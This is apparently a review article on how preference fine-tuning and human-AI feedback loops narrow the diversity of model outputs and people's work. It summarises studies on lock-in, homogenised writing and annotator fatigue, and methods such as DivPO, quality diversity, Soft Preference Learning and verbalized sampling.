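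Sharpness mattered a good deal. With a sharpness of 1, the classes stayed nearly balanced for all 20 rounds. These runs approximated unlimited choice sets, for which the idealised rule predicts that the odds of an airplane grow 2.7-fold each round and that its share passes 90% within five rounds. The real network evidently learned much less from each round's picks than it would under that rule. This gap is a reason to be careful with any forecast of how many rounds lock-in would take.

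Other models behaved in broadly similar ways. A second image model reached about 59% airplanes after ten rounds in each of three runs, and its pictures became blurry. When Wei and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on news stories with a simulated reader who preferred sports, it converged on sports. When they trained it only on an equal mix of topics, its output was still uneven, so balanced reference data doesn't guarantee a balanced model.

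### Choosing which reference data to add

If reference data are expensive, a developer may want to buy only enough to keep certain kinds of output from disappearing. Wei and colleagues aimed for frogs, horses, ships and trucks to each make up at least 8% of the pictures. They assigned these four classes high costs, from 25 to 30 per picture, to represent rare material, and gave airplanes and automobiles a cost of 1.

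The method relies on reference data to guarantee each class a minimum share, however people's taste drifts. For each possible fraction of reference data, a standard optimisation program finds the cheapest mixture that keeps this minimum at 8% or more for every protected class. The cheapest solution overall used 33% reference data. Each protected class made up about 24% of that data, which gives a minimum share of about 8% (0.33 × 24%). Automobiles, which were cheap, filled the remaining 3% of the reference data.

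| Reference data | Fraction of training data | Cost per round | Frogs | Horses | Ships | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes equally | 50% | 41,000 | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| All classes equally | 80% | 65,600 | 11.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 10.5% |
| Designed mixture | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

After 20 rounds, the designed mixture had met the goal for all four classes, at about two thirds the cost of the equal mixture that also met it. With GPT-2, the method fell slightly short. World news ended at 14%, below the 15% target, even though 90% of the training data were reference data.

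The designed mixture protects only what the developer thought to list. It contains no birds, cats, deer or dogs, so those classes depend entirely on what the choosers pick. For real pictures or prose, someone would have to decide in advance which styles to protect, including unnamed styles that few people like.

### Traces of a loop in real conversations

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar loop in people's actual messages to chatbots. They reasoned that users pick up ideas from a model, and the next version is trained on what those users write and repeats those ideas to everyone. If so, users' messages should become less varied, and the decline should speed up after each new version.

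Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a website over a year. After removing about 98,000 conversations that looked automated, they had a language model list the concepts in each one, such as "climate change" or "government research". A clustering program arranged the resulting 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broader groups towards the root. The main analysis covered only the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

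To measure diversity, they imagined drawing two concepts at random from users' messages and finding the smallest group in the tree that contains both. If the tree has T concepts and that group has S, the diversity is

D = 1 − log(average of T/S) / log T.

In a tree of 10,000 concepts, two unrelated concepts meet only at the root, so T/S is 1. If every pair is unrelated, D is 1. If every pair falls within a group of 100, T/S is 100 and D is 0.5. If all the concepts are identical, D is 0. Close pairs count heavily, so if half the pairs are unrelated and half fall within a group of 100, D is 0.57, below the 0.75 average of the two cases. This measure treats two messages about neighbouring subjects as more alike than two about distant ones, which a count of topics does not.

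Qiu and colleagues used a regression kink design to detect the effect of an update. They fitted one curve to the diversity scores before the website switched to a new version and another to the scores afterwards, then tested whether the slope changed abruptly at the switch. An abrupt change would suggest that the update had an effect, because most other influences, such as shifts in who uses the site, would change the slope gradually.

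Over the year, the diversity of value-related concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. At all three updates with enough data, the trend turned downwards. For two of them, the downturn held up fairly well on other measures. For the third, a GPT-3.5 update in early 2024, only two of the six measures showed a significant decline, and one moved in the opposite direction.

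They also followed the most active 1% of users individually, adjusting for language, conversation length and time. Diversity was lower after updates on all six measures, but the drop was statistically significant on only two, and the main measure was not one of them (p = 0.07). The six measures come from the same messages and overlap in what they count, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

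Even a clear drop after an update could have several explanations. A new version differs from the old one in abilities and manner as well as training data, so people may use it for different things. Users could have moved some work from GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and the GPT-4 record has a four-month gap. Qiu and colleagues call their findings early-stage evidence and write that they aren't certain why the drops occurred. They suggest a better test, in which a browser extension alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen users.

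The measure also concerns the subjects people bring to a chatbot. Someone who starts asking ChatGPT only about tax law may still enjoy as many kinds of poetry as before. WildChat can show that messages narrowed, but not that anyone's taste did.

#### Why trust could close the loop

Qiu and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect such a loop, though for beliefs about facts rather than taste. In their setup, each user gathers some evidence and also consults an AI system that has learned from all the users. Users treat the system's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they and others told it earlier. They therefore count the same evidence twice, and then again in the next round.

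Let N be the number of participants including the AI system, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each user's view, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's answer. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group becomes more and more certain of a false answer. Otherwise it reaches the truth. With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 on both sides are enough to produce false certainty. Qiu and colleagues note that the real weights probably shrink as a group grows, because people give each person in a poll of millions less weight than each friend they talk with.

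They then simulated 100 language-model agents that held views on four political and social questions and repeatedly consulted a shared adviser. On each question, the agents' views eventually clustered near one extreme. In the example they show in detail, the views started out divided around the middle, so averaging alone would not explain the shift. The language model's biases may have contributed, since the same model played all the agents and the adviser.

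The theorem doesn't apply directly to taste, because taste has no true value for a group to miss, but the same double counting might occur. If earlier outputs helped form a user's preferences, and a developer treats that user's choices as independent evidence of what people like, the training data will overstate how much people originally wanted those outputs.

### More alike, but better liked

Experiments on AI-assisted writing have found clearer effects, though on the writing rather than on taste. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports the best-known one, in which 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. A third had no help, a third could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had help.

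Readers rated stories by writers who could get up to five AI ideas 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than unaided stories, and also found them more enjoyable. But the stories written with AI ideas were more alike. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, their average score was 0.87 points higher than that of unaided stories when writers could get one idea, and 0.72 points higher when they could get up to five. These differences are larger than they seem, because the scores for unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using AI but the group produces a narrower range of stories.

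Repeated selection could narrow a model without any change in readers' taste. If a company trained its next model on the stories that readers enjoyed most, it would select more of the AI-assisted ones, which resemble each other.

One result in the experiment relates to taste. Readers reported that the stories with up to five AI ideas did more to change what they expected from future stories. But they answered right after reading, and nobody checked whether they later liked different stories. A change in expectations could also broaden taste as easily as narrow it.

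### When people only approve or reject

The person's role affects how similar the results become. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI one day and another with ChatGPT on a second day. For the second story, they randomly assigned the students to three ways of working. In one, the AI did everything from the idea to the editing, and the student could only accept or reject the result. In another, the student supplied the idea and outline, and the AI wrote the text. In the third, the student and the AI worked together throughout.

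| How the story was written | Average similarity to the group's other stories |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.647 |
| Student supplied the idea and outline | 0.710 |
| Student and AI worked together throughout | 0.743 |
| Student only accepted or rejected AI output | 0.779 |

Accepting or rejecting is the closest of these to a selection loop, and it produced the most similar stories. On average, each of these stories mixed more genres than the others did, about 4.1 compared with 3.5 for stories written without AI. But they mixed much the same genres, so the collection as a whole was less varied. A person judging one output at a time could not have noticed this.

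The students who only approved or rejected the AI's output did not seem to come to like it. They were less satisfied with the process than the other groups and expressed less pride in their stories, and some called the output "generic" or "flat". This is a counterexample to the idea that people must like whatever their choices lead to, although one session is too short to show how liking would develop.

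The comparison between the three AI groups is more reliable than the comparison between the two days, because all the students wrote without AI first, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the difference between the days. The students used ChatGPT 3.5, which is several generations old, and Hosanagar and Ahn caution that newer models may give different results.

### Has writing outside the laboratory become more alike?

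Field studies are harder to interpret. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a human–computer interaction conference, summarises Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts. They found that language models kept the core content intact but made the writing more uniform and less complex.

Something similar seems to have happened with code. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied entries to contests on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, from 2019 to mid-2026. The entries' wording grew more alike, and more contestants started their random number generators from 42, a long-standing programmers' joke. But Burtch found no evidence that their approaches to the problems had converged, so looking only at the surface of the code would overstate how much variety had disappeared.

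Measurement is also a problem because a common similarity measure can respond mostly to text length, as Liu and Shu (2026) show in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*. They compared 20,000 Reddit comments using only the first 10 words of each, then the first 150. With one widely used type of embedding, average similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968, although the comments were the same.

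Comment length accounted for most of a difference Liu had found in an earlier analysis, in which conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, while liberals' comments changed far less. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, the replacements reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups. An apparent convergence among 575,000 answers on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange was entirely due to length.

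Their criticism applies mainly to comparisons over time, because people's comments get longer or shorter for many reasons. Doshi and Hauser's writers all had to write eight sentences, and Liu and Shu treat the effect in that experiment as real. Controlled experiments therefore provide stronger evidence than the open internet that AI help makes people's work more alike.

### Do the effects last without the AI?

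If using AI changes people and not only what they produce, the effect should remain when they work without it. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) reports a test of this in which one group generated ideas with ChatGPT and another without it. Thirty days later, both groups did a standard task without ChatGPT, listing unusual uses for an object. The first group was no longer more creative than the second, but its ideas were still more alike.

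*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) found a similar after-effect. Participants given strategies by a language model produced less varied ideas both while they had its help and afterwards, when they worked unaided.

These results are better evidence of a lasting change in people than anything measured on finished stories, but they are weak evidence about taste. A person who lists the same uses for a brick as everyone else may be remembering a method they learned from ChatGPT, and might still rate an odd idea as highly as before if somebody else suggested it. Changes in vocabulary are similarly weak evidence. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites evidence that words ChatGPT favours became much more common in spontaneous speech within two years of its release.

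AI ideas can also make people's ideas more varied. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), participants saw example ideas before adding their own, which then became examples for later participants. Their ideas were more diverse when some of the examples came from an AI system, but no more creative on average. The AI examples may have worked like reference data, bringing outside material to a group whose members would otherwise have copied each other. This would fit with the other results if the effect depends on whether AI adds to people's existing sources or replaces them.

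Exposure might change people's standards directly. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) cites older experiments in which people rated faces lower after seeing very attractive ones. Image generators can supply an unlimited number of such attractive faces. The paper describes the effect on how people judge real faces as unclear. Lower ratings right after seeing attractive faces may only mean that people are using the scale differently.

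### When the reference data come from AI users

According to Peter and colleagues, evidence that models have narrowed and make their users' work more alike suggests a feedback loop. The two findings fit together, but the loop can run entirely through what people produce. If people publish more uniform writing because a chatbot helped with it, and developers train the next model on that writing, the model may narrow even if every reader's taste stays as broad as ever.

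This weakens the protection that reference data offer. Wei and colleagues assume that the reference data never change. In the example with A and B, 30% reference data would then make an even split the only equilibrium. But suppose half of that supposedly independent material comes from people who use the model, and repeats its current mixture of A and B. The loop again has two stable outcomes, with either A or B at about 68%, and an early lead can decide which. To judge how well its reference data work, a company would need to know how much of the data its own model, or a similar one, had shaped.

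## Which diversity-keeping methods work in preference fine-tuning?

Reference data protect variety less well once a model has influenced them, so developers also need ways to keep outputs varied during training or use. Several methods do this with a modest loss of quality, at least in small models judged by automatic measures. Some closely resemble techniques from interactive evolution, and others have no counterpart there.

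### Putting unusual candidates forward

People can choose an unusual candidate only if the program shows them one, so some breeding programs add random new candidates or use novelty search. Developers can do something similar in preference fine-tuning when they decide which answers people compare or which comparisons to train on.

*Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) takes the first approach. Its method, AEPO, picks a diverse and representative set of answers for annotators to compare, so that the model learns more from each comparison. In its experiments, training worked best when the answers were both varied and good. But comparing varied answers doesn't guarantee that the trained model will produce varied ones. If annotators usually prefer the more typical answer, showing them more unusual ones only gives the model more examples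 of unusual answers being rejected.

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach. Its method, DivPO, has the model write a pool of answers to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. Answers that score within ρ of the highest form the top group, and those within ρ of the lowest form the bottom group, where ρ is a percentage of the range between the highest and lowest scores. DivPO pairs the most unusual answer in the top group, as the chosen one, with the least unusual answer in the bottom group, as the rejected one, then trains on the pair with ordinary DPO.

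Suppose the model writes these six answers and ρ is 30%:

| Answer | Score | Probability under the model | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40% | Top |
| B | 8 | 2% | Top |
| C | 7.5 | 10% | Top |
| D | 5 | 8% | Neither |
| E | 2 | 15% | Bottom |
| F | 0 | 1% | Bottom |

Standard training would choose A and reject F. DivPO chooses B, which is good but rare, and rejects E, which is bad and common. With ρ at 0%, the two methods pick the same pair. Besides the model's own probabilities, Lanchantin and colleagues tried word rarity and an AI judge's opinion as measures of how unusual an answer is.

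They first trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to invent people with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The original model named more than 10% of them Astrid. The table shows the share of attributes that were unique among 10,000 attempts, averaged over the three attributes and counting only correctly formatted answers:

| Model | Unique attributes | Correctly formatted | Quality score |
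|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 24% | 46% | 0.141 |
| Online DPO | 9% | 100% | 0.139 |
| Online DivPO (word frequency) | 54% | 100% | 0.141 |

"Online" means the program builds new pairs from the latest model's answers throughout training. Lanchantin and colleagues report this result as a 45.6% improvement over DPO, but 45.6 is the difference in percentage points, and DivPO's share is more than six times DPO's. The comparison with the original model probably understates the gain, because the original produced fewer than half as many valid answers, and smaller samples contain fewer repeats.

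Every correctly formatted answer received the same reward in this task, so DivPO could reject a valid answer just for being common. As in novelty search, an answer then loses its advantage as it becomes more common.

The gains were smaller in writing. In one test, the models listed five words for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's and scored 6.4% lower on quality. For the title "The Eyes of the World", DPO's 16 lists contained 31 different words, with "witness" appearing 11 times, while DivPO's contained 58. When the original Llama turned the lists into one-paragraph stories, those from DivPO's lists had 15% more distinct words than those from DPO's and were 2% lower in quality. With ρ at 50%, the DivPO stories had 30% more distinct words but scored lower than the original model's stories.

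A reward model produced all these quality scores, and no people compared the results. The reward model's scores also determine which answers enter the top group, so DivPO preserves variety only among answers that score well. If the reward model gives unconventional work a low score, as HPSv3 does with *The Scream*, DivPO cannot choose that work for being unusual. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a related method, CRPO, that instead adds novelty and surprise to the reward.

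### Keeping many winners

In quality diversity, someone has to define which kinds of output to keep. That is feasible for floor plans, but it is harder to say in advance which features make two pictures of a bear interestingly different.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, proposed learning the kinds from people's judgements of similarity. A judge sees three pictures and decides whether the second or the third is more like the first. The program describes each picture by a few numbers and adjusts them until the distances between pictures agree with the judgements. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three descriptions and the judge picks the second picture, training minimises

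max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃)),

where D is distance and m is a safety margin. With m = 1 and distances of 2 and 5, the result is zero and nothing needs to change. With distances of 4 and 3, the result is 2, so training moves the first two pictures closer together and the third further away.

These numbers define the grid for MAP-Elites, which keeps the best picture in each cell. As the search finds better pictures, the program collects more judgements about them, updates the numbers and builds a new grid.

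Repeatedly updating the learned measure of difference improved the results in a test with a robot arm. The researchers used a formula to answer the similarity questions, so they knew the true measure. On a scale that combines quality and variety, the final collection scored 75 out of 100 when the program used the true measure, 56 when it kept updating a learned measure, and 32 when it learned the measure once from random early solutions. What people notice about rough early candidates may be a poor guide to how good ones differ.

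Ding and colleagues then applied the method to Stable Diffusion, an image generator. For 100 simple prompts, the average distance between pictures was 0.517, compared with 0.405 for ordinary sampling that kept the pictures closest to the prompt. The new method's pictures also matched the prompts slightly better. However, the same AI model, itself trained on human similarity judgements, both guided the search and measured the distances, which probably favoured the method. A blind study with 50 people provides better evidence. Participants judged the new method's set more varied in 67% of responses and the ordinary set more varied in 25%. They preferred the new method's set in 58% of responses and the ordinary set in 32%.

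*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) presents a similar, independently developed method and tests it on standard quality-diversity benchmarks. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026), which cites Ding's paper, applies quality diversity to language models by evolving prompt embeddings.

Ding's method searches for varied pictures without changing the generator, so it doesn't show whether an archive can preserve a model's diversity during training. Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) tested this in *EliteReplay* on a language model that writes database queries. Before training, they used MAP-Elites to build an archive of correct queries from the base model, with separate cells for different ways of solving each problem. The program repeatedly picked an approach missing from the archive and prompted the base model to rewrite an existing solution in that style. During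 reinforcement learning, a small part of each update trained the model to reproduce queries from the archive.

The base model's first attempt was right 25% of the time, and every training method tested raised this to more than 50%. In 128 attempts at a problem, the model trained with the archive found an average of 9.1 different correct strategies, compared with 6.2 for the best alternative method. It kept 62% of the base model's correct strategies, while the alternatives kept 34 to 39%.

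The archive also helped with ambiguous requests. "Employees of a department", for example, could mean the current staff or everyone who ever worked there. In 128 attempts, the model covered both meanings for 27% of such requests, compared with 14% for the best alternative. The base model did better than both, at 37%.

Moussa and colleagues could check whether a query was correct by running it, and they used a separate AI model to label the approaches. For poems or pictures, people or a reward model would have to decide what to keep in the archive. The experiment shows that an archive can slow narrowing in model training, but we can still only infer by analogy that it would work with human preferences.

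### Separate lineages

Picbreeder's users could disagree because each could start a new branch. The closest equivalent in model training is a separate model for each person or group. Suppose 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B. At the optimum, a single model with the usual penalty (β = 0.1) makes A about 98% of the time. If each group has its own model, one makes nearly all A and the other nearly all B. The effective number of kinds across all users rises from about 1.1 to 1.96, but each user still sees little besides their favourite.

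Personal models also lack a benefit of branching, the chance to build on other people's work. Stanley got his car by starting from somebody else's alien face, and a person who sees only their own model's output can't do that. If all the personal models start from the same fine-tuned model, they also share any narrowing it already has.

A personal model may also be more likely to narrow its user's taste. In Hornsby and Love's account, a chance choice can grow into a firm preference if the person keeps choosing among similar options. A shared model partly protects against this because other people's choices also affect it.

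There is little direct evidence on which methods preserve diversity. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a way to choose better training pairs for personalised writing. Most datasets for this task contain only one answer per prompt, so developers have to construct the comparisons themselves, and training on the wrong pairs can improve the score being optimised while making the writing worse. The paper addresses the quality of the writing, not variety between users or within one user's model.

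### Controlling the penalty's two parts separately

Slocum and colleagues propose a method called Soft Preference Learning that gives each of the KL penalty's two parts its own coefficient. If h is the weight on entropy and β the weight on cross-entropy, training maximises

average reward + h × entropy − β × cross-entropy,

and the best possible model becomes

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/h) × exp(r(y)/h).

When h equals β, this is the usual formula. Raising h reduces the effect of the reward and also evens out differences in the reference model. The table shows what this does when β is 0.1. In the first case, the reference model makes A and B equally often and 80% of choices favour A. In the second, A and B are equally good but the reference model makes A 20 times as often:

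| h | A's share when 80% prefer it | A's share when A and B are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (usual method) | 99.9999% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 65% |
| 1.0 | 80% | 57% |

In the first case, the model's output matches people's choices when h = 1. The second column shows that the method also helps with an imbalance that changing β alone can't fix.

Developers can get more varied text more simply by raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each word or part of a word more random. But at a temperature of 1.4, the DPO model's stories contained many non-words, because one bad choice can lead to more. Soft Preference Learning instead adjusts the probabilities of whole answers without changing their ranking, so the most likely answer stays the most likely.

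Slocum and colleagues tested their method on Mistral 7B, another small open model, using human comparisons of chatbot answers. They used three measures of diversity and three of quality. Their method offered a better trade-off between diversity and quality than DPO with a higher temperature in all nine combinations of these measures. It also beat DPO with more careful sampling methods in six of the nine.

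Quality still fell at high settings, because every unlikely answer gains some probability, including the many bad ones. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium math problems. On hard school math problems with 128 attempts, the new method beat DPO by 10%, because trying different approaches was more useful than repeating the most likely one.

One way to avoid promoting bad answers is to reward rarity only in good ones. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, change the reward for correct answers to

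r(y) − γ log π₀(y),

which gives rarer answers a larger bonus. When they gave the bonus to all answers, it helped on Countdown, a number puzzle with many solutions, but hurt on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems where correct solutions vary less. Their full method, which also lowers the reward for rare wrong answers, improved results on every task they tried, for both single and repeated attempts.

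This bonus is the opposite of typicality bias, which adds a multiple of log π₀(y) to the reward. If γ matched the strength of the bias, the two would cancel out. In principle, developers could use the bonus to correct for this bias in human preference data, but they would need a way to decide which answers are good enough to qualify, whereas Gai and colleagues worked on problems with checkable answers.

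### Asking for several answers at once

Changing the prompt can recover some variety without any training. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) replace a request like "tell me a joke about coffee" with something like "generate five jokes about coffee and their probabilities". They argue that a narrowed model answers the first request with the most typical joke and the second with the most typical collection of jokes, which is closer to the range it learned in pretraining. For example, a direct request for a US state mostly produced California and Texas. When Claude Sonnet 4 listed states with probabilities, these closely matched how often the states appeared in a large collection of training text.

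In creative writing, this method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did and improved human ratings by 25.7%. It recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Larger models gained more, and users could get more variety still by asking only for low-probability answers. Zhang and colleagues found no loss of factual accuracy or safety.

Verbalized sampling may not need the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking only for a list of answers worked about as well or better. On a set of simple questions with many possible answers, GPT-4o reached 93% coverage after 100 answers with a plain request for a list and 78% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%. The questions didn't ask for stories or poems, so the probabilities could still help in creative work.

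Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their Olmo 3 experiments that changing how a model is used after training can't solve the problem alone. But the change they tested was turning off the model's written reasoning, which is very different from asking for a varied list. The results are compatible if prompting restores some of the lost variety and training has made the rest hard to recover.

In a selection loop, developers could also use a better prompt to generate the answers that people compare, which would give annotators more kinds of answers to choose from. Whether the next model became more varied would still depend on which answers they chose.

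### Planning an answer with tags

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that separates choosing what to write about from choosing how to write it. During pretraining, an AI model adds short tags to each passage, such as its topic, location and characters, and the model being trained learns to produce tags and then text that fits them. The examples in supervised fine-tuning also have tags, but the model isn't penalized for errors in predicting them. It therefore learns to write better answers without picking up the examples' narrower range of subjects. When someone asks for a story, the model first generates tags, perhaps Baghdad and a character's name, and then writes a story to match.

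The researchers trained models of three sizes and measured how varied their stories were in features such as genre, location and main character. The scores are averages of entropy, and the last row shows how much of the usual loss the method prevented:

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Standard supervised training | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
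| Training with tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Loss prevented | 73% | 56% | 85% |

Adding tags had little effect on ability. On nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, the largest model with tags averaged 62.3% and the standard one 62.4%. For the smaller models, the gap was little more than a point, with the tagged version ahead at one size and behind at the other.

This method is harder to use in practice because developers have to add the tags before pretraining. When Springer and colleagues introduced them only during fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, not much higher than with standard training. So the method can't easily help a model that has already been pretrained.

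Springer and colleagues also tested several kinds of prompting, including asking for multiple stories in one answer. In existing models from two families, such requests increased variety but didn't restore it to the base model's level. This supports the more cautious reading of the results on verbalized sampling.

The experiments did not include preference training, which could undo the benefit. People who compare two stories may prefer one for its subject, and training on their choices would then favour some tags over others. Developers could ignore the tags during preference training too.

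### Tired and inconsistent annotators

Interactive evolution's remedies for fatigue included shorter sessions, coarser scales and easier comparisons. Annotation work already uses pairwise comparisons, but people who do it for hours still get tired. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in several batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, which may mean they had stopped thinking about each item. The trend was clear for two annotators, and their agreement with others fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became common. This suggests that annotators should work in short sessions. However, sentiment labels have more or less correct answers, and judging which of two stories is better may tire people differently.

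Another idea is to give each task to someone fit to do it. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes a system that takes mood and fatigue into account, but tests it only on simulated annotators.

Researchers can measure consistency by repeating some items without telling the annotators. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. This rate could occur without any change in taste, since someone who picks their real favourite 80% of the time will agree with themselves in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases.

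The participants could call an answer "slightly better" or "much better", and the slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the strong ones to test models. A coarser scale makes sense for testing, as it did in interactive evolution. But if developers also dropped slight preferences from the training data, they would remove many cases where both answers were acceptable. The reward model would then be trained mostly on clear wins and might learn to exaggerate small differences.

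Hidden repeats can also reveal a change in standards. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled whether they found a stock phrasing in research papers annoying. One gave the same label both times to 61 of 80 repeated items, and the other to 67. One annotator called 5.6% of the phrases from a set of recent papers annoying in the first batch and 10% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so gradual fatigue is an unlikely cause. The annotator may have become more sensitive to the phrasing or used a lower threshold that day.

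This is one of the few measurements of drift in a judgement close to taste, but it comes from one person over a short time.

Larger datasets also contain many inconsistencies. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the median annotator in PRISM gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. Some of these differences may be reasonable, because the prompts were not identical.

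Whether tired annotators make models more or less varied depends on how they choose. If a third of their choices are random, an 80/20 preference looks like 70/30, which weakens selection, but with β = 0.1 the best possible model still favours the majority's answer by nearly 5,000 to one. If they pick whichever answer feels most familiar, they strengthen typicality bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes checking preference data for such systematic changes within each rater, because the reward model may learn them and pass them on. Averaging over many annotators cancels random errors but not a shift that affects most of them in the same direction.

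### Where the comparison with interactive evolution fails

In interactive evolution, fatigue limits how far a population can narrow, because the user eventually stops. Fatigue doesn't limit preference fine-tuning in the same way, because a company can replace tired annotators and a reward model can keep scoring outputs indefinitely. A standard reward model also ignores repetition, so it gives the fiftieth watercolour the same score as the first. DivPO partly makes up for this by counting an answer's frequency against it.

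The number of annotators matters as well. Because preference fine-tuning pools many people's choices, the model may hardly change if one annotator's taste narrows.

Variety is also easier to recover in a language model than in a breeding population. Once a gene value has disappeared from Dawkins's biomorphs, only a chance mutation can bring it back. After fine-tuning, developers still have the base model, and they can sample from it, build an archive from it or start again. Verbalized sampling suggests that the fine-tuned model also retains some of the variety it no longer produces by default. Ordinary users of a commercial model usually have access only to the fine-tuned version. Base models also become a weaker safeguard over time if developers pretrain new ones on text that earlier models helped to write.

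Almost all tests of these methods measured the outputs, not the people choosing among them. Lanchantin, Slocum and Springer used reward models or AI judges to judge quality. Ding and Zhang asked people to judge the results, but did not track whether their preferences changed. In the drift model of Wei and colleagues, more balanced outputs would pull taste towards the middle and weaken selection. People might instead ignore the unfamiliar pictures and keep choosing the same kind. A method could then keep a model varied while its users' tastes narrowed.
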